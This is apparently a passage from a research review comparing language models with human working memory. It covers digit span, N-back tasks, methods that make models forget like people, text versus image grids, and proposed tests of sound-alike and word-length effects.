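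*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 50 people on ten memory tasks. These included digit span, N-back up to N = 3, recalling stories and answering questions about routes on a memorised map. People recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled all the sequences of up to 20 digits. The models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4, were also nearly perfect on the other tasks.

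Near-perfect N-back scores are hard to reconcile with the scores de Langis and colleagues reported for models of similar size. The studies used different models and prompts, and neither traced the models' internal computations. The difference in scores is a good reason not to treat one model's N-back score as a fixed capacity.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models forget like people. Asking them to imitate a person with limited memory often made little difference. A better method was to have a model summarise what it had read in four labelled notes and answer using only those notes. They used four because people can hold about four chunks of information. This brought the models' digit-span scores much closer to people's, but the mistakes were still different. With the notes, models often recalled just the beginning of a sequence. After one wrong digit, they got the next one wrong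 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people.

### Words, pictures and sounds

None of these studies compares a verbal side task with an equally difficult non-verbal one. Emura and Sugawara used only sums, which the models read and solved as text. Some of the N-back studies vary the material a model has to remember, but they don't test whether words or pictures distract it more.

Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a spatial version of N-back in which an X moved around a grid made of text characters. The model did worse than with letters, but the grid was also harder to read. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same sequence of positions as either text grids or images. The model's d′ was higher with text.

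When asked where the X was in a single grid, the model was right 77 to 82 percent of the time with images and 54 to 70 percent with text, so the images weren't simply harder to read. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence that models remember better in words, because a grid of underscores with one X is not much of a verbal description. At N = 2 and 3, the model's answers also fitted 1-back better than the assigned task, so many of its errors probably came from doing the wrong task.

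Both studies found that models did better with larger grids, even though they had more positions to keep track of. In a larger grid, the X returns to a recent position less often, so there are fewer lures. Liang and colleagues found that these repeats made non-matches harder to reject on grids of at least four by four. Interference can explain the better performance on larger grids more easily than a limit on the number of positions a model can store.

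None of the studies tests whether items that sound alike interfere with one another. Letter N-back would be a convenient test, because the names of b, d, p and t rhyme in English and those of many other consonants don't. A model whose errors depend on how letter names sound should confuse b with d more often than with k. Researchers would also have to check that the model's vectors for b and d aren't unusually similar for some other reason.

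The nearest evidence on word length comes from Wang and Sun, who found that accuracy also fell when they made the values longer. However, they measured length in tokens, and a longer value gives a model more tokens to get wrong, whereas the human finding concerns words that take longer to say. A closer test would compare words that are equally common and have the same number of tokens, but take different amounts of time to pronounce.
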